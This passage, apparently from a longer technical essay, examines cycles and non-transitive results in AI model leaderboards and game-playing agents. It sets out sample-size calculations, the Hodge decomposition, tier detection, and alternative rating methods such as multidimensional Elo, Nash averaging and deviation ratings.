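In Lotto theory, equilibrium cycles occur only among members of the same tier, and cycles among random strategies occur only among players with almost equal budgets. The measurements broadly fit this pattern. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments contradict each other most when the models it compares are close in strength, and the Arena loops with the largest deviations in Xing's test involve related models, such as two versions of GPT-4.

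This agreement is only weak support for Lotto, because most other explanations predict it too. Every cycle includes at least one result that goes against the overall order of strength, and both noise and small pairing effects reverse close results more easily than lopsided ones. Lotto also doesn't explain why cycles would peak at middle ratings, since its top tier can contain cycles as easily as any other.

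Some equally rated models in the Kaggle chess list also use very different numbers of tokens, so a cycle among equally rated agents could include very different compute budgets. Confirming this would require a record of each agent's compute.

### Compute is missing from the records

Arena's vote records aren't enough to test this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses each vote's two model names, winner, time, language and task type. Some names reveal a model's size, which let Bakshi and colleagues compare large and small models from the same family, but many don't. Some Arena datasets also include the answers, so a researcher could count the visible tokens, but that count would miss hidden reasoning and training compute. The chess and Xiangqi studies sort human players by rating and have no comparable measure.

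*Beyond Arrow* (2026) analyses HELM benchmark data that include each model's running time and output tokens. It treats measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters and looks for any three whose majority votes form a cycle among three models. It finds such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. A slow, accurate model can lose the vote to a fast one because two of the measures favour using less compute. The cycles come from disagreements between measures rather than from matches, so they show that models rank differently on quality and compute use, but not whether an agent with less compute can beat one with more.

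Of the pools discussed so far, *The Token Games* comes closest to allowing a test because its records include both token counts and individual duels, but each pair of entries met too few times.

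## How an evaluation could detect and report tiers and cycles

An evaluation designed to test the Blotto argument would need compute records and enough games between every pair of agents. It could proceed as follows:

1. Record each agent's training compute and match compute.
2. Play every pair, including pairs far apart in compute.
3. Estimate the win matrix, with a margin of error for each entry.
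4. Test whether the results are additive and, if they aren't, whether they contain cycles.
5. Sort the agents into groups and check whether the groups behave like Lotto tiers.
6. Refit the ratings under other match schedules.
7. Publish the win matrix along with the ratings.

The sample sizes and worked examples below are new calculations unless the text names a source.

### Choosing agents and recording compute

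Running several designs at several compute budgets helps separate the effect of compute from the effect of design. Four designs at five budgets make 20 agents and 190 pairs. If each budget is four times the one below, the largest is 256 times the smallest.

The range needs to be wide because a Lotto budget might grow more slowly than compute. Two groups of equal size separate into tiers at a Lotto budget ratio of 3:1. If budgets grew with compute at the rate that would fit the Hex results, reaching that ratio would take about four times as much compute. At the rate that would fit the Connect Four results, it would take about 39 times as much.

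The organisers should record the cap on match compute and the amount each agent used, including hidden reasoning. They should also log how each agent divided its compute among moves or problems, to see whether it gave up some contests to win others, as a Blotto player does. The agents must stay fixed throughout, because a retrained agent is a new competitor.

Playing distant pairs makes the ratings less precise. Wang and colleagues calculated that, if the Bradley-Terry model is true, matching 100 models by similar strength instead of at random cuts the total variance of their ratings by 37% with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million. But a leaderboard that skips distant pairs can't show whether a large gap in compute makes winning almost certain.

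### How many games to play

A common standard for sample sizes is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To tell a win rate $p$ from 1/2, this takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent games. For $p = 5/9$, that is about 630. Two programs that always make the same moves would just repeat one game, so the organisers need to vary the openings, prompts or random seeds.

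| Goal | Games per pair |
|---|---|
| Tell 2/3 from 1/2 | 68 |
| Tell 5/9 from 1/2 | 630 |
| Show that Low, Middle and High aren't additive | 76 |
| Confirm the cycle of Low, Middle and High | 830 |
| Confirm a cycle with three win rates of 5/9 | 940 |

Confirming a cycle takes more games than confirming one win rate, because all three results must be significant at once. An evaluation could show that the results aren't additive, and therefore that Elo's formula is wrong, with far fewer games than it needs to confirm a cycle, because the three advantages add up around the loop and the test needs only their sum.

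Searching a large pool for cycles raises the risk of false alarms. Twenty agents form 1,140 sets of three, and some could look like cycles by chance. After correcting for testing all 190 pairs, an evaluation would need about 2,100 games per pair, or about 400,000 in total, to confirm a cycle in which each agent beats the next 5/9 of the time.

A two-stage search needs fewer games. The organisers could play 200 games per pair, pick the ten strongest candidate cycles and test those with new games. Reusing the original games would be misleading, because the candidates were selected partly by chance. With a correction for ten tests, the second stage needs about 1,470 games for each of at most 30 pairs, which brings the total to about 82,000. The first stage would miss some real cycles. With 200 games per pair, the favoured agent wins more games than its opponent in all three pairs of a 5/9 cycle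 84% of the time.

### Testing the whole pool

A test of the whole pool can detect departures from Elo that are too small to see in any one pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops such a test and proves that with $n$ agents and $k$ games for every pair, the smallest typical departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Doubling the number of agents therefore lowers this threshold as much as doubling the games per pair.

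They also prove that a departure of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ can make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average wins. The total-wins rule for round robins still holds, because it applies to maximum-likelihood ratings, while their analysis uses a spectral method, which derives ratings from a Markov chain. Evaluators should therefore report their fitting method as well as their model.

### Splitting advantages into ratings and cycles

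The Hodge decomposition, a technique borrowed from geometry, measures how far a pool is from additive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, apply it to the log-odds of the win matrix, $A_{ij} = \text{logit}(P_{ij})$. Each agent's rating is its average advantage over all $n$ agents, counting its advantage over itself as zero:

$$r_i = \frac1n\sum_j A_{ij}.$$

Whatever the rating differences don't explain is the cyclic part, $C_{ij}$, which is an average over loops of three agents:

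$$A_{ij} = (r_i-r_j) + C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_k \left(A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}\right).$$

Elo can reproduce the win matrix exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero.

Low has an advantage of 39 Elo points over Middle, Middle has 39 over High, and High has 120 over Low. Low's rating is therefore (39 − 120)/3, or about −27, Middle's is 0 and High's is +27. The Bradley-Terry fit, which matches average win rates instead of average log-odds, gives similar ratings of −26, 0 and +26.

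| Pairing | Advantage | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low over Middle | +39 | −27 | +66 |
| Middle over High | +39 | −27 | +66 |
| High over Low | +120 | +54 | +66 |

The cyclic part is a rock-paper-scissors pattern of 66 points in every pairing. It accounts for three quarters of the total sum of squares, and it is larger than the rating part in both pairings where Elo ratings give the wrong favourite.

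Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced this use of the decomposition for data with missing pairs. They fit the ratings by least squares and treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also split the remainder into a local part, from loops of three agents who have all met, and a global part, from longer loops. They suggest that if the local part dominates, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of distant ones can be trusted. That pattern would fit a pool with tiers. In a complete round robin, however, the global part is always zero because every longer loop breaks up into loops of three, so the organisers would have to look at which loops of three are strongly cyclic and how far apart their members rank.

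Most random error ends up in the cyclic part. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and ratings can absorb only 19 independent patterns of error, which leaves 171 for the cyclic part. With 200 games per pair, equal agents would typically appear to have cyclic advantages of about 23 Elo points. An evaluator can estimate how large a cyclic part to expect from chance by simulating the same schedule from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, as Xing did with Arena votes.

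### One figure for intransitivity

Hamilton and colleagues turn the decomposition into one statistic:

$$I = \frac{1+\lVert\text{cyclic part}\rVert}{1+\lVert\text{rating part}\rVert}.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over the whole matrix. Values above 1 mean the cyclic part is larger. For Low, Middle and High, the statistic is 1.25.

Hamilton and colleagues tested the statistic on simulated players who chose rock, paper or scissors at random, with a coin flip to settle draws. In one experiment, three players could choose only rock or scissors. The statistic was 1 when all three played each move half the time, 0.37 when they played rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time respectively, and 0.31 when they played it 90%, 50% and 10%. In the other experiment, each player favoured a different one of the three moves. The statistic was 2.25 when they played their favourite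 two thirds of the time and 5.47 when they played it 90% of the time.

Estimates from simulated games approached these values. They gave a clear indication after far fewer games, but close agreement took more than 1,000 games per pair. Estimates needed more games when the game was more cyclic.

The statistic can be low even when a tier contains a cycle. Suppose Top is added to the pool. Its certain wins have infinite log-odds, so the matrix needs smoothing first. With 1,000 games per pair and half a win added to each side of Top's pairings, the statistic drops from 1.25 to 0.10. The cycle is still intact, but the rating part has grown greatly while the cyclic part has barely changed. An evaluation should therefore find the tiers first and calculate the statistic separately within each.

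The figure also depends on the units, because of the 1s in the formula. Using Elo points instead of natural logarithms would make the figure for Low, Middle and High 1.71, but the dividing line would still be 1.

### Every complete set of results forms ordered groups

If every pair of agents has played and one side has won the majority of games in each pairing, an evaluation can put two agents in the same group when a chain of majority wins leads from each to the other. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for example, all three belong in the same group.

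Every member of one group then beats every member of any lower group. If *a* in one group beat *b* in another, but some member of *b*'s group beat some member of *a*'s group, a chain of wins would run from *b* through its own group, across to the other group and on to *a*. Together with *a*'s win over *b*, this chain would form a cycle, which would put both agents in one group. A cycle between groups would merge them in the same way, so the groups form a strict order. A group with more than one member has at least three, and some cycle passes through all of them.

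Finding the groups takes only a count of the opponents that each agent beats. Sort the $n$ agents by this count. A boundary falls below the top $k$ agents if their counts add up to

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k(n-k),$$

which is the number of pairings among themselves plus the number against everyone below. Top beats three opponents and Low, Middle and High beat one each. The formula gives 3 for $k=1$, which matches Top's count, and it doesn't match for $k=2$ or $k=3$. The groups are therefore Top alone and the other three together.

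Finding such groups is not evidence that compute works like a Lotto budget, because every complete set of results without ties contains them. If the pool is additive and agents are 10 Elo points apart, each agent forms its own group and beats every agent below it, even though it wins only 51.4% of its games against the next one down. The whole pool can also form a single group.

The groups are also sensitive to error. If a few lucky games make the weakest agent appear to beat the strongest, the whole pool can merge into one group. To guard against this, the organisers can count any result too close to call as a win for both sides. The groups remain strictly ordered, but some may contain near-ties instead of cycles. Nash clustering can divide the groups further, because an equilibrium need not use every member of a cycle.

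### Telling Lotto tiers from other groups

Unlike the mathematics of majority results, Lotto theory predicts that the groups will correspond to budgets and that agents in a higher group will almost certainly beat those in a lower one.

Suppose six agents fall into two groups of three, and the higher group contains the three with the most compute. This would happen by chance one time in 20. But any theory in which compute makes agents stronger also predicts this result, so the result isn't specific to Lotto.

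Near-certain wins are more informative, and they take few games to check. If the higher group wins 300 games without a loss, its chance of losing is below 1% with 95% confidence. Just 23 straight wins would reject the 87.5% win rate of the informed duel at a budget ratio of 4:1. But a steep Elo curve could also produce near-certain wins at large compute ratios, so the evaluation should plot win rates at several compute ratios. With two equal groups, Lotto win rates rise from 83% at a budget ratio of 2:1 to 100% at 3:1, while an Elo curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

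A more specific test would change the pool in which the agents train. In Lotto, players with a quarter of the others' budget never win when the two groups are equally large, but they win 9.8% of the time when the richer players outnumber them ten to one. If agents adapted as the theory assumes, about 30 games between rich and poor agents trained in the ten-to-one pool would probably include at least one win for a poor agent. Running the games would take little compute, but training the agents would take a lot, and the experimenters would first have to estimate how compute translates into Lotto budgets.

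Evaluators need to check cycles separately against the compute records. When an agent with less compute beats one with more, logs of where each agent spent its compute could help evaluators determine whether the winner divided it better.

### Refitting the ratings and publishing the matrix

Once the organisers have a win matrix, they can calculate the final ratings for any schedule without playing more games. It is useful to compare an equal round robin, a schedule that pairs agents with similar ratings, one that pairs agents with similar compute budgets, and the schedule the leaderboard actually uses. The organisers can also remove each agent in turn or add copies of it. If two agents change order, as Low and High did when they rarely met, the organisers should report this alongside the published ranking.

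Hamilton and colleagues use the term "Elotope" for the set of all final ratings that different schedules can produce. It is a single point for an additive pool and grows as the pool becomes less additive. Hamilton's doctoral thesis gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether a set of ratings belongs to it.

A published summary of the example could look like this:

| Agent | Lotto budget | Group | Win rate within group | Round-robin rating within group | Range when one pairing never meets |
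|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 | 1 | – | – | – |
| High | 4.83 | 2 | 55.6% | +26 | −39 to +93 |
| Middle | 4.5 | 2 | 50.0% | 0 | −66 to +66 |
| Low | 4.17 | 2 | 44.4% | −26 | −93 to +39 |

The table gives no rating gap between Top and the others because no finite gap fits. For AI agents, one column for training compute and one for match compute would replace the Lotto budget. The full release should add the number of wins and games for every pair so that other researchers can repeat the tests.

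### Ratings with more than one number

Some rating methods can represent cycles directly. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in the 2018 paper, keeps an ordinary rating and adds at least two numbers per agent to approximate the cyclic part. With two extra numbers, $x$ and $y$, the prediction is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i-r_j + x_iy_j-y_ix_j\right).$$

The researchers fitted it to results among seven versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen, which include the cycle described earlier.

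| Pairing | Measured | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position evaluator beats move proposer | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move proposer beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats position evaluator | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two pairings, and the new method in none. Over all eight programs, the typical error fell from about 11 percentage points to 5, and the logarithmic loss fell from 1.41 to 1.27. But the method was fitted to known results, and it used 24 numbers, with some constraints, to describe 28 pairings. The table is too small to show how well the method predicts new results.

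The disc model of Bertrand and colleagues uses only two numbers per agent, $u$ and $v$, and predicts $P_{ij} = \sigma(u_iv_j - v_iu_j)$. If every $v$ is positive, there are no cycles. The ratio $s = u/v$ then measures strength, while $v$ measures consistency, in the sense of reliably beating weaker agents and losing to stronger ones:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\left(v_iv_j(s_i-s_j)\right).$$

This solves the earlier problem, in which player 1 narrowly beats both others and player 2 beats player 3 in 95% of games. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce all three results. Player 1 is the strongest, but its consistency is so low that its games are always close.

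Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, one pair of numbers per agent can represent only a pool with no cycles or a pool with a cycle through every agent. A pool with Top above a cycle of Low, Middle and High is neither, so each agent needs a second pair. In simulations, they mixed an Elo game with a purely cyclic one, hid 20% of the pairings and predicted their results from the rest. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

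| Share of Elo game in the mixture | Elo | Disc model, one pair | Disc model, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 18.4 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 25.1 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 28.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On win matrices from real games played by programs, the gains over Elo were largest for Blotto and a simplified form of poker. The extra numbers didn't help in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In matrices of pure noise, the extra numbers made predictions worse because the model fitted the noise.

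They also fitted the model to games between people. They found no cycles among strong chess players on Lichess when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result agrees with Sanjaya and colleagues' finding that cycles become rarer at higher skill levels.

### Ratings that copies can't change

Multidimensional Elo still depends on how many copies of each agent are in the pool, because its ordinary rating is an average over the whole pool. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove this dependence. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the pool, and the first player's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other. Each agent's rating is its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture of agents. If there are several equilibrium mixtures, the method uses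 the most even one.

Their example has three agents in a cycle, each of which beats the next 99% of the time. Adding a copy of one agent raises the average advantage of the agent that beats it to about 200 Elo points and lowers the average advantage of the agent that loses to it to about −200. Under Nash averaging, the agent and its copy share the weight that the agent had alone in the mixture, and every rating stays at zero.

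Low, Middle and High would all be rated zero under Nash averaging too, so the method discards the differences in average success that correspond to their budgets. If Top joined the pool, the mixture would consist entirely of Top, and the ratings of the other three would depend only on their results against Top, which are identical.

Small errors can also cause large jumps in ratings. In another of the paper's examples, two agents are almost even with each other, and a third beats one of them and loses to the other. If the win rate between the first two crosses 50%, the third agent's rating falls from zero to about −261 Elo points. With a finite number of games, chance alone could cause this.

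Lanctot and colleagues found similar instability when they rated eight programs on 54 Atari games. Nash averaging used only four of the games. After they added human scores and a program that plays at random, it again used four games, but only one of them was among the first four.

Their alternative treats each game or task as a voter, as in the five-sport example. One voting method, maximal lotteries, finds the equilibrium of a game in which the payoffs are the margins of the pairwise votes. It always picks a candidate that beats every rival, if there is one, and adding copies of a candidate can't distort the result. Removing the winners and repeating the calculation produces levels. For 25 language models from 2023 on eight tasks, this put each of the top six models on its own level and two models on the seventh. The method's main weakness is that it uses only each voter's ranking, so a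 narrow win on a task counts as much as a wide one.

Simple voting methods can also predict well. Lanctot and colleagues ranked 52,958 people who played the seven-player game Diplomacy and checked the rankings against games they had held back. Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents each player beats by majority, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo, but the Borda count did significantly worse.

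Deviation ratings extend Nash averaging to games with more than two players. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws everyone's strategies together and no player would gain by committing to one strategy in advance. A strategy's rating is the change in a player's average payoff from committing to it, so the highest possible rating is zero. The algorithm picks the equilibrium by making the largest rating as low as possible, fixing the ratings that it can't lower further and repeating this for the rest. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the ratings equal those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

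They applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Two players each chose a model, and a third chose a task and earned more when the two models' scores on it differed widely. In data from August 2024, four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was good at a different task, such as writing code or summarising. Elo ratings nearly matched plain averages, and both separated the four models. Whether the tie is an improvement depends on the user, since someone who only needs summaries would do better to look at the scores for that task.

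| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Elo | Games or win rates | A rating and at least two other numbers | Copies change the ratings |
| Disc model | Games or win rates | At least two numbers per agent | One pair can't represent a cycle below a stronger tier |
| Nash averaging | Complete win matrix or task scores | A rating against the equilibrium mixture | Ties within cycles and sudden jumps |
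| Maximal lotteries | Rankings or pairwise votes | Levels, with probabilities inside them | Ignores how large each win is |
| Deviation ratings | Complete payoff table for any number of players | A rating of zero or below | Ties among specialists |

### When a single number is enough

Bertrand and colleagues concede that their scores are harder to interpret than Elo. A buyer choosing a model wants a ranking, and a table of 190 win rates doesn't give one. Elo also works with sparse data and can predict results between agents that have never met. Hamilton and colleagues point out that no measure of intransitivity can do this, because filling in missing results from ratings would assume the transitivity being tested.

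Methods that can represent cycles often predict only slightly better than Elo, or slightly worse, as in the tests by Tang and colleagues and by Bakshi and colleagues described earlier. The large gains over Elo came from Blotto, games designed to be cyclic, and small tables with complete results.

A leaderboard can keep Elo as its main ranking if it fits the ratings to an equal round robin and publishes the win matrix beside them. It could also flag each pairing where the lower-rated agent wins significantly more than half the games. With enough games, it would flag Low against Middle and Middle against High, but not High against Low.
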